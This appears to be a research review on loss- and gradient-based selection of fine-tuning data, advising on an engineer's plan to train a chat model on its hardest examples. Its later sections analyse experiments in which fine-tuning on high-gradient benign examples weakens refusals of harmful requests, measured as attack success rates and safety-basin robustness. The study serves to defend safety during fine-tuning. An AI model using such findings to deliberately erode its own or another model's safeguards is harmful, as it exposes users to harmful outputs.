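The squared loss is in the table because sampling in proportion to the loss, without correction, minimizes it. Katharopoulos and Fleuret derived this in their 2017 paper. They draw example $i$ with a probability $p_i$ proportional to its loss and multiply its gradient by $1/(Np_i^k)$. The average update is then proportional to

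$$\sum_i L_i^{1-k}\,\nabla L_i = \frac{1}{2-k}\,\nabla \sum_i L_i^{2-k}$$

The correction is complete at $k = 1$, where the model minimizes the ordinary loss, and absent at $k = 0$, where the exponent is 2. The chosen value, $k = 0.5$, gave a final test error of 7.44% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.77% for the full correction and 7.97% for uniform sampling. Weakening the correction did not help on a word-prediction task, where the final perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 130.5, compared with 129.9 for the full correction and 130.3 for uniform sampling.

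Long training can cancel the effect of fixed weights. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) weighted one class of examples up to 256 times as heavily as another. The weights strongly shifted the networks' predictions early in training, but much later, networks trained with very different class weights made nearly the same predictions. The likely explanation comes from theory about linear models. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, further training mainly enlarges its scores, and the examples nearest the boundary between classes come to dominate the loss whatever their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

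This is unlikely to make the engineer's plan work. In a fine-tuned BERT model, the predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, and people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. The weights' effect also fades only if the model can fit the training data completely, and it can't fit four conflicting answers to one question. The engineer also wants to remove 12,000 examples, and when Byrd and Lipton removed examples of a class instead of giving them less weight, the effect on predictions lasted.

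### Learnable and unlearnable hard examples

Training examples with wrong answers usually have a high loss, so every method above tends to emphasize them. In *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) measured the damage by assigning random labels to part of CIFAR-10 and training on a third of the examples, chosen by Selective-Backprop.

| Share of images with random labels | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, Selective-Backprop |
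| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4.28% | 4.39% |
| 25% | 8.53% | 12.28% |
| 50% | 13.27% | 33.73% |

On clean data, Selective-Backprop nearly matched ordinary training and needed a third of the backward passes to reach a target error. When some labels were random, it selected the images with those labels more often than the clean ones. Jiang and colleagues had also seen higher final error with 20% wrong labels, but not with 10%. Hu and colleagues (2021) selected examples by the model's uncertainty instead of its loss, which helped with random labels but did slightly worse than selection by loss when half of the images were pure noise.

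Even a low error rate could matter for the company. If 5% of its 15,000 answers were wrong, that would be 750 answers. In the worst case, all 750 would be among the 3,000 highest-loss answers the engineer selected, making up a quarter of them.

RHO-LOSS, from Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tries to tell learnable hard examples from the rest. It looks for the example that would most improve predictions on held-out data, but training on every candidate to find out would cost too much. Bayes' rule offers a way around this. The improvement in the log-probability of the held-out answers from adding an example equals the improvement in the log-probability of that example's answer from adding the held-out data. The method approximates the second quantity with a small model trained only on the held-out data:

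$$\text{reducible loss} = L_{\text{current model}} - L_{\text{held-out model}}$$

RHO-LOSS selects the examples whose loss under the current model most exceeds their loss under a second model trained on held-out data. The difference is small for an example the current model has already learned, because its loss under that model is low. A mislabeled example might have a loss of 5 under both models, for a difference of zero. The difference is also small for outliers, since the held-out data contain few similar cases. A learnable example might have a loss of 5 under the current model and 0.5 under the second, so the method would select it. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million web images with noisy labels, RHO-LOSS reached a target accuracy in 18 times fewer steps than uniform sampling and ended with 2% higher accuracy. However, each step requires more computation. If the method scores ten candidates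 for every example it trains on, scoring takes over three times as much computation as the training step. Mindermann and colleagues propose running the scoring in parallel on additional machines.

This distinction would remove wrong answers from the engineer's selection, but probably not format mismatches. A small model trained on held-out customer-service data would quickly learn that many answers in this dataset are terse. It would give "Paris" a low loss while the chat model gave it a high one, so the reducible loss would be large. That is correct for this task, because the company's data call for short answers. But these examples may not deserve most of the training, since a model can probably learn a change of style from far fewer than 3,000 examples.

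Sorscher and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found that keeping the hard examples helps only when data are plentiful. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selection by scores of this kind is generally unsuitable when it keeps 30% of the data or less, because most such methods then do worse than a random subset. The engineer would keep 20%, which is below that threshold. The threshold may be lower for the company, because a pretrained model starts with much of the knowledge that a small dataset would otherwise have to supply, but a random subset is still the natural comparison.

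### Tests with equal computation

Few of the speedups above held up in a stricter test on language models. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) pretrained a BERT-like model of 120 million parameters with each method and converted all computing times to their equivalent on one reference machine. They also repeated the 12-hour runs without counting the time spent selecting examples, so that each method made as many updates as ordinary training. They measured how useful the resulting models were with GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which higher scores are better.

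| Measure | Ordinary training | Selective-Backprop | RHO-LOSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLUE score after 6 hours | 77.1 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| GLUE score after 24 hours | 78.3 | 77.9 | 77.8 |
| Validation loss after 24 hours | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| GLUE score, free selection | 77.8 | 77.9 | 77.2 |
| Validation loss, free selection | 2.21 | 2.23 | 2.19 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against the idea itself. The time spent selecting examples explains why the methods did worse under equal time, but even without that overhead, neither method clearly beat random batches. RHO-LOSS reached a slightly lower validation loss but also a lower GLUE score.

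Part of the disagreement with earlier papers comes from the step size, which engineers usually reduce gradually during training. A network tends to perform best only after this reduction is complete. If a fast method finishes its schedule in 12 hours and ordinary training takes 24, a comparison at 12 hours is unfair to ordinary training because its steps are still large. Kaddour and colleagues gave every method a schedule that ended with its time budget, and they list Jiang and colleagues' Selective-Backprop paper among those that made the unfair comparison. Jiang and colleagues had also tried a faster schedule and a constant step size and found similar trends, so the schedule may not explain all of their gain. The redundancy of small image sets could explain some of it.

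### Results for larger language models

A much milder form of loss-based weighting has since shown some benefit in pretraining. *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining* (Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2025) rescales the losses to a range from −1 to 1. If $h$ is the rescaled loss, the weight is proportional to $e^{s/r}$ with $s = \min(h+1, 1)$. Every example above the middle of the range gets the same weight, so the hardest examples count no more than moderately hard ones. The method mostly reduces the weight of easy examples. The weights start nearly uniform and become more uneven as $r$ falls during training.

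A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on 175 billion tokens averaged 51.14% over 19 tasks, compared with 49.79% with equal weights, and did better on 14 of them. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 46.56% to 47.55%. The gains are small, but the weighting adds almost no computation because training computes the losses anyway. In smaller models, the weighting made predictions of computer code slightly worse.

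Sow and colleagues' work gives two reasons to doubt the engineer's plan to drop the easier four fifths of the data. Their analysis caps each weight at twice the uniform weight to exclude the extreme weights of robust optimization, which tend to overfit outliers. Under that cap, the best choice in theory is to drop the easier half of the data and double the weight of the rest, but they report that this performs poorly in practice. The theory also assumes that a single set of parameters minimizes the loss of every example, so it leaves out the conflicts between examples that make weighting risky.

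When the weights apply to whole data sources, the best weights can even favor sources with low loss. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on general knowledge and mathematics in a ratio of seven to one. Doubling the relative weight of the mathematics, with the data unchanged, raised the score on grade-school math problems from 27.7 to 38.6 and the score on a broad knowledge test from 31.4 to 32.3. Their automatic rule sets each source's weight in inverse proportion to the square root of its loss, and it gave mathematics about 2.3 times the weight of the knowledge data. Mathematics was therefore the low-loss source, and robust weights would have shifted emphasis toward the knowledge data instead. With code added and 240 billion training tokens, the automatic rule raised the average over five benchmarks by 7.84 points. Most of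 these comparisons come from single runs, but the largest gains are too big to dismiss for that reason.

Hard prompts, meaning questions with a low success rate, have a different effect in reinforcement learning. In GRPO, if all eight of a model's attempts at a question fail, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update. A question the model solves 1% of the time gives a mixture of successes and failures in only about 8% of groups of eight, compared with over 99% for a question it solves half the time. Questions the model almost never solves therefore mostly waste the computation spent on generating answers. In supervised fine-tuning, an answer the model is very unlikely to produce gives a large update each time it appears in training. This difference makes the recommendation in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* more plausible for reinforcement learning than for the company's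 data. Reinforcement learning is still vulnerable to a wrong answer key, which could reward the model's rare mistakes that happen to match it.

### Fine-tuning a capable model

Large gradients may mean something different in an aligned chat model, which has finished pretraining, than they do early in pretraining. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) uses a score that is high when the gradient norm is high. It gives high-scoring examples more weight early in pretraining, when they drive learning, and less weight later, because in a well-trained model they are often noise or outliers. In fine-tuning on new data, some large gradients will still come from information the model should learn, such as a company's product names.

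There is less direct evidence on this kind of training than citations suggest. *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for selecting and weighting data during training, cites a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues as showing that emphasizing hard samples improves continual training. But Sow, who worked on that paper, and colleagues describe its method as focusing on examples with medium loss. If that description is right, the paper supports leaving out the hardest examples as much as the easiest.

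The clearest result for aligned models concerns preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that models learn these pairs in a consistent order across training runs, and that training on the most difficult pairs worsened results for four language models on two datasets. Its method, Selective DPO, leaves those pairs out. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, by 9–16 percentage points over ordinary DPO.

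Selective DPO measures difficulty by validation loss, the loss on a pair that the model did not train on. This is close to the quantity RHO-LOSS subtracts, so Selective DPO removes pairs that remain hard to predict after training on other pairs. The threshold depended on the model's capacity, so a hard pair that harms one model may be useful to a more capable one, and the result does not establish a fixed level of difficulty to avoid. The result also comes from training on pairs of answers, so the company cannot assume a gain of the same size from training on single answers.

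On task performance alone, the case for uncorrected emphasis in fine-tuning is modest. Giving less weight to examples the model already predicts well can save some computation if the dataset is large, redundant and mostly correct. The evidence does not support the stronger claim behind the engineer's plan, that the highest-loss examples are the best ones to keep. Those examples include wrong answers and outliers, and in current language models the methods with measured gains either limit their influence or remove them. The large speedups come mainly from image classifiers and do not carry over to BERT at equal computing time. Before adopting the plan, the company should at least test whether training on the hardest 3,000 examples works better than training on a random 3,000 for the same amount of time.

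## What happens to refusals when training uses high-gradient examples

Bach and colleagues ran an experiment much like the engineer's plan, but they measured its effect on refusals. From the 15,000 instructions and answers in Dolly, they made three sets of 3,000: the examples with the largest gradient norms, a random sample, and the examples with norms closest to the median. They computed the norms once, under the aligned model, before fine-tuning. They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each set for three passes with identical settings, and sent each resulting model the 520 harmful requests from AdvBench.

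| Training examples | ASR, Qwen-2.5-7B | ASR, LLaMA-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the aligned model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 3,000 with the largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| 3,000 at random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| 3,000 with moderate gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Qwen answered about 11 of the 520 requests before fine-tuning, 66 after training on random examples and 96 after training on the high-gradient ones. Random examples therefore caused more than half of the increase seen with high-gradient ones. Compared with random selection, choosing the examples with the largest gradients raised the share of requests answered by between five and six percentage points, and choosing those with moderate gradients lowered it by between five and seven.

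A rate near 15% measured on 520 requests has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of requests alone. The gaps between high-gradient and random selection are probably too large to be explained by this sampling error. LLaMA's increase after moderate selection, from 3.2% to 4.9%, is only nine requests and could be noise. Bach and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated training runs for this experiment, so it is hard to know how much the numbers would change in another run. Moderate selection raised ASR by a factor of 2.8 on Qwen, which is above the range of 1.5 to 2 that they report, though LLaMA falls within it.

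Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) independently support the general finding. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, they found that some harmless examples weaken refusals far more than randomly chosen ones do.

### How well the remaining refusals withstand further changes

A company usually fine-tunes a model more than once, so it also matters how easily the next change would break the refusals. Bach and colleagues estimate this with a score called VISAGE. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the score to measure the safety basin, the region of parameter values around an aligned model in which it still refuses harmful requests.

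To compute the score, one picks a random direction in parameter space and scales it so that the part belonging to each layer is as long as that layer's own parameters. One then adds $\alpha$ times this direction to the model and measures the ASR, $S(\alpha)$, in percent. A value of $\alpha = 0.5$ changes every layer by half its own length. VISAGE is the average margin between the measured ASR and complete failure:

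$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-a,\,a)}\big[\,100 - S(\alpha)\,\big] \quad \text{for } S(\alpha) < 100$$

A model that refuses every request everywhere from $-a$ to $a$ scores 100. The condition on the right excludes altered models that answer every request.

Peng and colleagues used $a = 0.5$, three random directions and 80 AdvBench requests, and detected refusals by keyword. The four chat models they compared all had an ASR of 2.5% or less, so ASR barely separated them. Their VISAGE scores did, and models with higher scores stayed safer after fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues average over 100 directions and choose $a$ separately for each model, so scores from the two papers are not comparable, and comparing Qwen with LLaMA within the second paper is doubtful too. The share of its original score (78.5 for Qwen, 67.7 for LLaMA) that each model keeps after fine-tuning is more informative.

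| Model and training examples | VISAGE | Share of original score | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from aligned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, high gradients | 48.8 | 62% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, random | 57.0 | 73% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen, moderate gradients | 65.5 | 83% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA, high gradients | 48.9 | 72% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA, random | 52.8 | 78% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
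| LLaMA, moderate gradients | 59.3 | 88% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The ranking is the same as for ASR, partly because a model that answers more requests without any alteration starts with a smaller margin. But the scores fell by more than that would explain. After moderate selection, Qwen's VISAGE score fell by 13 points while its ASR rose by only 3.7. LLaMA's VISAGE score fell by 8.4 points while its ASR rose by 1.7. A company that checks only ASR after a careful round of fine-tuning could therefore miss a loss of robustness that matters in the next round.

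The last two columns give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two models' predicted probabilities differ, which is zero if they agree exactly. Training on high-gradient examples left both models farther from the aligned model and closer to the pretrained model it came from. Bach and colleagues take this as evidence that such examples reverse what alignment changed, though their analysis of gradient directions supported this only modestly. The same divergences would also result if all three sets moved the model back in the same way and the high-gradient set moved it farther. The comparison does not include the divergence between the aligned and pretrained models before fine-tuning, which would be useful to know.

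### A filter that runs on every batch

For practical use, Bach and colleagues propose a method that selects examples during training instead of beforehand. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Compute the loss of every example under the current model.
2. Keep the examples whose loss is within one standard deviation of the batch average.
3. Compute the gradient norm of each example that remains.
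4. Find the median of these norms.
5. Select the examples closest to the median, up to a share $\rho$ of the original batch. The default is $\rho = 0.2$.
6. Train on the selected examples.

The loss filter keeps about 68% of the examples, so it would pass about 22 from a batch of 32, and the model would train on 6 of those. Unlike in the first experiment, the method removes examples with a very high loss before using any gradients, and "moderate" means close to the median of one filtered batch, under a model that keeps changing.

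The loss filter may account for much of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR). Bach and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in a row with different values of $\rho$, and measured an average ASR of 2.7% at $\rho = 0.1$, 6.0% at 0.2, 5.5% at 0.4 and 6.6% at 0.6. Random selection gave 11.8% and training on everything gave 16.6%. At $\rho = 0.6$, the method trains on almost nine tenths of the examples that pass the loss filter, so the gradient step removes only about 8% of the batch. They expect larger values of $\rho$ to behave more like random selection, but 6.6% is much closer to the results at smaller values of $\rho$.

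Either the loss filter provides most of the protection, or a few examples with extreme gradients do most of the harm. A run with only the loss filter would show which, and it would take little compute because it doesn't need a separate gradient for each example. The method probably doesn't protect refusals mainly by training on less data, since tripling the share of examples used for training from 20% to 60% hardly changed the ASR.

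### Four tasks in a row

The main test of the method has four stages. Bach and colleagues trained each model on Dolly, then on GSM8K (grade-school math problems), MedMCQA (multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams) and SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension), with one pass over each. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. Besides ordinary training, random selection and gradient clipping, they compared the filter with three other methods:

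- KL regularization adds a penalty when the model's predictions depart from those of the aligned model.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for earlier tasks.
- O-LoRA learns each new task in directions at right angles to those of earlier tasks.

The table gives the ASR on AdvBench, averaged over the four stages and three random seeds, with the reported standard deviations.

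| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 36.7 ± 13.6 | 44.2 ± 22.5 | 16.6 ± 7.7 |
| Random selection | 31.1 ± 14.3 | 31.9 ± 23.3 | 11.8 ± 5.8 |
| KL regularization | 33.5 ± 13.4 | 43.6 ± 21.6 | 17.8 ± 7.0 |
| EWC | 17.4 ± 6.7 | 40.2 ± 11.8 | 14.1 ± 3.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 ± 19.7 | 23.3 ± 28.0 | 6.8 ± 6.5 |
| Gradient clipping | 31.2 ± 13.8 | – | – |
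| Moderate gradients | 10.2 ± 7.1 | 18.3 ± 17.3 | 6.0 ± 5.4 |

Moderate selection has the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) on all three models. Random selection is the closest comparison because it also discards data. Moderate selection's ASR is lower than random selection's by 67% on Qwen2.5, 43% on LLaMA and 49% on Qwen3.

The standard deviations are too ambiguous to show which of these differences are reliable. Bach and colleagues label them as variation over three seeds, but also attribute the large ones to differences between the four training stages. A method with a low ASR after one task and a high ASR after another would then have a large standard deviation even if every seed gave the same results. The 0.8-point lead over O-LoRA on Qwen3 is too small to count as a difference under either interpretation.

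The results are clearer on HarmBench, which includes direct harmful requests, requests with added context and optimized jailbreaks. LLaMA had an ASR of 27.8% after ordinary training, 17.2% with random selection, 10.0% with O-LoRA and 5.0% with moderate selection. The reported spreads were between 1.4 and 5.6 points. EWC had the worst result, 31.0%. Bach and colleagues say that EWC also worsened LLaMA's safety on AdvBench, but its ASR there was 40.2%, slightly below the 44.2% after ordinary training.

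The order of the tasks mattered as much as the choice of examples. When LLaMA learned MedMCQA before GSM8K, the ASR was 1.0% instead of 18.3% with moderate selection, and 7.8% instead of 31.9% with random selection. When SQuAD came directly after Dolly and GSM8K came last, the ASR was 0.8% with moderate selection and 15.5% with random selection. Moderate selection did better in every order, which is good evidence for its advantage. But the ASR differed by a factor of 18 between two orders of the same data, which is larger than any effect of selection in the table above, and gradient norms alone do not explain this difference.

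The result is not specific to Dolly. On Qwen2.5, replacing Dolly with Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 39.8% with ordinary training, 19.0% with random selection and 10.4% with moderate selection.

### The effect on task performance

Leaving out the hard examples did not lower the models' overall task accuracy. The table shows accuracy averaged over GSM8K, MedMCQA and SQuAD after each of the last three stages.

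| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 59.1 | 46.5 | 54.2 |
| Random selection | 58.9 | 46.8 | 55.0 |
| KL regularization | 61.0 | 46.4 | 54.8 |
| EWC | 59.5 | 46.2 | 55.0 |
| O-LoRA | 55.7 | 47.9 | 58.8 |
| Moderate gradients | 60.9 | 46.4 | 58.1 |

KL regularization performed marginally better than moderate selection on Qwen2.5, and O-LoRA performed better on the other two models, although Bach and colleagues describe moderate selection, their own method, as having the highest overall performance. Still, moderate selection was the only method that came close to the best performance on both Qwen models and was also the safest.

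Much of the gain on Qwen3 comes from retaining earlier tasks rather than learning new ones better. Right after training on GSM8K, Qwen3 solved 76.6% of the math problems with ordinary training and 69.9% with moderate selection, so the filter initially made the model worse at math. After training on MedMCQA, its math score was 44.1% with ordinary training and 67.4% with moderate selection. With random selection, the score fell from 76.6% to 53.4%. A company that trains on only one task would get the lower initial score without the later benefit.

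If the training answers for the MedMCQA multiple-choice questions were all single letters, every batch had equally short answers, so the filter could not have protected the math skills by removing the short ones.

In the four-task setting, Bach and colleagues also tried training on the examples with the smallest gradients. The resulting model was safer than one trained on moderate-gradient examples, but it learned the tasks slightly less well.

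| Model | ASR, low gradients | ASR, moderate gradients | Task average, low | Task average, moderate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | 10.2% | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 18.3% | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | 6.0% | 56.3 | 58.1 |

The differences in ASR are small compared with the spreads reported for moderate selection. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differ more clearly. On Qwen2.5, for example, low-gradient selection scored 50.2, moderate selection 42.5 and ordinary training 38.2. As Bach and colleagues note, a company that cares more about refusals than about a point or two of accuracy may reasonably prefer the low-gradient examples.

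They also say that high-gradient selection is the worst choice for both safety and task performance. Their results support only the safety claim, because none of their tables includes a task score for high-gradient selection. This omission matters to the engineer, whose whole argument is that the hardest examples teach the most. The experiment shows how much the plan is likely to weaken refusals, but not whether the company would get a better customer-service model. The earlier evidence on keeping only the hardest fifth of a dataset suggests that it might not.

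No single experiment compares low, moderate and high gradients. The claim that ASR rises steadily with gradient norm rests on combining the Dolly experiment, which has no low-gradient set, with the four-task experiment, which has no high-gradient set. The claim is plausible, but the two experiments used different tasks, step sizes and numbers of passes.

The filter also makes training slower. On one H100 processor, an epoch of Dolly took 21.6 minutes with it, compared with 14.4 minutes for ordinary training and 14.8 for O-LoRA. The filter takes longer because it computes a separate gradient for each candidate and then discards most of them. Random selection skips this step, so it should be several times faster than ordinary training or O-LoRA. Katharopoulos and Fleuret's methods avoid computing separate gradients by estimating their norms from a forward pass, and a similar estimate might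 work here.

### Short answers and large gradients

In Bach and colleagues' audit of Dolly, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the high-gradient group, 54.6 in the moderate group and 201.7 in the low-gradient group. The moderate group had an average loss of 2.33 and an average norm of 3.89.

These averages fit their explanation that large gradients come from format mismatches rather than unusual content, but the category evidence is less decisive. Classification makes up 28.6% of the high-gradient group, about twice its share of Dolly as a whole, and closed questions, which come with a passage containing the answer, make up 15.2%. More than half of the group falls in other categories, and the averages don't show how many of those answers are also terse.

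Since length and gradient norm go together so closely, one has to ask how much of the difference in norm is simply an effect of length. A rough estimate is possible. If the gradients of the $T$ tokens in an answer were independent noise of typical length $s$, the expected squared length of their average would be $s^2/T$, and the norm would be about

$$\|g_i\| \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Under this assumption, an 11.5-token answer would have a norm about 4.2 times that of a 201.7-token answer, even if the model predicted the tokens of both equally well. *In Good GRACEs* measured a norm that falls as one over the logarithm of the length, which gives a smaller factor.

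| Groups | Ratio of answer lengths | Effect of length by $\sqrt{T}$ | Effect of length by $\log T$ | Measured ratio of norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High and low gradients | 17.5 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 12.4 |
| High and moderate | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Moderate and low | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

Length alone could account for a factor of two to four of the twelvefold gap. These figures are rough because they assume every answer in a group has that group's average length, and because the logarithmic rule comes from solutions to math problems. The rest of the gap probably comes from how badly the model predicts the tokens, which also depends partly on length.

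*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the loss of individual tokens in Dolly answers. The first token usually has a high loss because a reply can begin in many ways. In short answers, the end marker also has a high loss because the model gives continuing a higher probability than stopping. If, for example, these tokens each have a loss of 6 and every other token has a loss of 1.5, an answer of one word and the end marker has an average loss of 6, while a 200-token answer with one such high-loss token averages about 1.5. In the paper's data, the losses of the 1,000 shortest answers ranged from 2 to 12, and those of medium and long answers were mostly between 1 and 4.

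Researchers who select data for performance had already run into this problem. The influence score in *LESS* originally favored short answers so strongly that it selected markedly worse training data. *LESS* corrects this by dividing out the gradient norms and comparing only the gradients' directions.

If short answers dominate the high-gradient group, they may be what weakens refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that the first few tokens of an answer receive the largest gradients, even in harmless fine-tuning. Those gradients may disturb the opening words on which refusals depend, and a very short answer consists almost entirely of these early tokens.

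Wang and colleagues tested whether answer length affects the attack success rate (ASR). They sorted Dolly by answer length, took five groups of 1,000 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each. They found no consistent relationship between length and ASR. The group with the shortest answers, about three tokens on average, had the lowest ASR, 1.82%.

This is the best available evidence that short answers are not dangerous merely because they are short, but the low attack success rate could partly reflect uninformative answers instead of intact refusals. A model trained on three-token answers will probably reply to harmful requests in a few words too. Llama Guard, the classifier used to label the responses, may find nothing unsafe in a reply of one or two words, even if the model has not refused. The test also covers only one model, and its settings differ from those of Bach and colleagues.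 For example, it uses ten passes over the data instead of three.

None of the comparisons so far holds answer length fixed, so they can't separate the effect of large gradients from that of terse answers. One test would be to choose high-gradient and low-gradient examples with answers of the same length. Another would be to rewrite the terse answers as full sentences with the same content and see whether the gradient norms and the ASR fall together. The second test would be especially useful to the company, because if the terse format weakens refusals, it could keep its hard questions and change only the form of the answers.

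Until then, if it wants the model to answer some questions with only a product code or a yes or no, it should keep in mind that those are the examples a gradient filter is most likely to discard from a dataset like its own.

### Why the clipping test does not rule out gradient size

Bach and colleagues used gradient clipping on Qwen2.5 to test whether the damage occurs because large gradients move the parameters too far. The ASR was 36.7% with a clipping limit of 1.0, 31.2% with 0.5 and 32.4% with 0.1, compared with 10.2% for moderate selection. They conclude that the problem lies in the particular examples and not in the size of their gradients. They describe this as a test on Dolly, but the figures for ordinary training and moderate selection are identical to the four-task averages, so both sets of results seem to come from the same experiment.

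The test shows that ordinary clipping is a poor defense, but it doesn't support the broader conclusion, because ordinary clipping shortens the average gradient of the whole batch and leaves the proportions within it unchanged. In a batch of 32 Dolly examples, about six will come from the fifth with the largest gradients. If those six each have a norm of 16.77 and the other 26 each have a norm of 3.89, the six contribute about as much in total as the other 26, both before and after clipping. Limiting the influence of single examples would require clipping each example's gradient before averaging, which this test did not do.

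The optimizer cancels much of the remaining effect. All of these runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam. As Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, point out, multiplying every gradient by the same constant $c$ leaves Adam's update unchanged:

$$\frac{c\,\hat m}{\sqrt{c^2\,\hat v}} = \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

Here $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are the running averages of the gradient and its square, and the formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If most batches exceed every limit tested, lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.1 divides almost all gradients by five, and AdamW undoes the division. In that case, one would expect the small, irregular differences seen between the three limits. There was also no unclipped run for comparison, because ordinary training already used a limit of 1.0.

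The same property of Adam complicates the simple explanation. In the first experiment, every example in the high-gradient set had a large norm, so AdamW would have scaled most of the difference away. The model should not have taken steps four times as long as with the moderate set, yet its refusals eroded much more. Something other than the raw length of the gradients probably contributed, perhaps the direction of the updates or their consistency. Adam moves a parameter furthest when successive gradients agree in sign, and 3,000 mostly terse answers may all push the model the same way. Raw length still matters in an ordinary mixed dataset, because the largest gradients dominate each batch before the optimizer rescales it.

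How far the parameters move also matters. Adam multiplies the update by the step size after rescaling, so the rescaling doesn't cancel the effect of the step size. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the most damaging of five groups of Dolly examples, the ASR was 71.3% at a step size of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and 13.9% at $1 \times 10^{-5}$. Qi and colleagues (2023) had seen the same tendency in other models. A smaller step size also slows learning of the task, so a fair comparison would train each run to the same task loss.

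## How the direction of an example's gradient affects safety

A filter based on gradient norm considers only the length of an example's gradient. In the first-order formula for the change in refusal loss, that length is one of three factors besides the step size:

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta \times \|g_{\text{safe}}\| \times \|g_i\| \times \cos\varphi_i$$

A negative cosine means the step makes refusals less probable. The norm of the safety gradient, $\|g_{\text{safe}}\|$, measures how sensitive the refusal loss is to small changes in the model's parameters. At any point in training, it is the same for every training example, so it doesn't change their ranking.

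Suppose the safety gradient has norm 1. A hard example whose gradient has a norm of 9 and a cosine of −0.02 with the safety gradient raises the refusal loss by $0.18\eta$, while an easy example with a norm of 1 and a cosine of −0.3 raises it by $0.3\eta$. The easy example does more damage, but a filter that removes examples with large gradient norms would keep it and discard the hard one. If the hard example's cosine were +0.02, the filter would discard an example that strengthens refusals.

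Gradient norm is a good proxy for harm only when most cosines are negative and vary less than the norms do. In the Dolly audit, the average norm in the high-gradient group was about 12 times that in the low-gradient group, so a typical low-gradient example would need a cosine 12 times as large to do equal harm. Such a difference is plausible because most cosines between gradients are close to zero, and 0.024 is 12 times 0.002. If the cosines were evenly spread around zero, large gradients would make a model's refusals less predictable without weakening them on average.

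### Where the largest gradients point

Bach and colleagues tested whether large gradients move a model back toward its pretrained state. They subtracted the aligned model's parameters from the pretrained model's to get what they call the reversion direction, and compared it with the gradients of 500 Dolly examples. The cosines were only about 0.006 when computed over all parameters, because two vectors with billions of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular. They therefore computed the cosine over only the 1,000 parameters in each part of the network that alignment had changed most.

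| Part of the network | Cosine, high norm | Cosine, middle norm | Correlation of cosine with norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, last layer, attention values | 0.119 | 0.104 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5, last layer, attention output | 0.276 | 0.244 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5, middle layers | −0.004 | −0.004 | 0.06 |
| LLaMA-3.1, last layer, attention values | −0.029 | −0.033 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA-3.1, last layer, feed-forward part | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.18 |
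| LLaMA-3.1, middle layers | −0.020 | −0.024 | 0.03 |

The correlations in the last layer are real but modest, with the norm accounting for 3% to 17% of the variation in the cosines (the squared correlation). It accounts for almost none in the middle layers or in LLaMA's last layer taken as a whole. Bach and colleagues call the support preliminary.

The sign of the cosine is a more serious problem. A training step subtracts the gradient, so a positive cosine between the gradient and the reversion direction means the step moves the parameters away from the pretrained model. Taken literally, the positive values in the table contradict the explanation they are meant to support. Bach and colleagues may have reversed the sign in their code without mentioning it, but their printed definition uses the gradient without a minus sign.

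It is also unclear which Qwen model they tested. The main text names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the appendix gives identical figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B and says they subtracted the parameters of the two 1.5B models. The test therefore probably used the smaller model, although the refusal experiments used the larger one.

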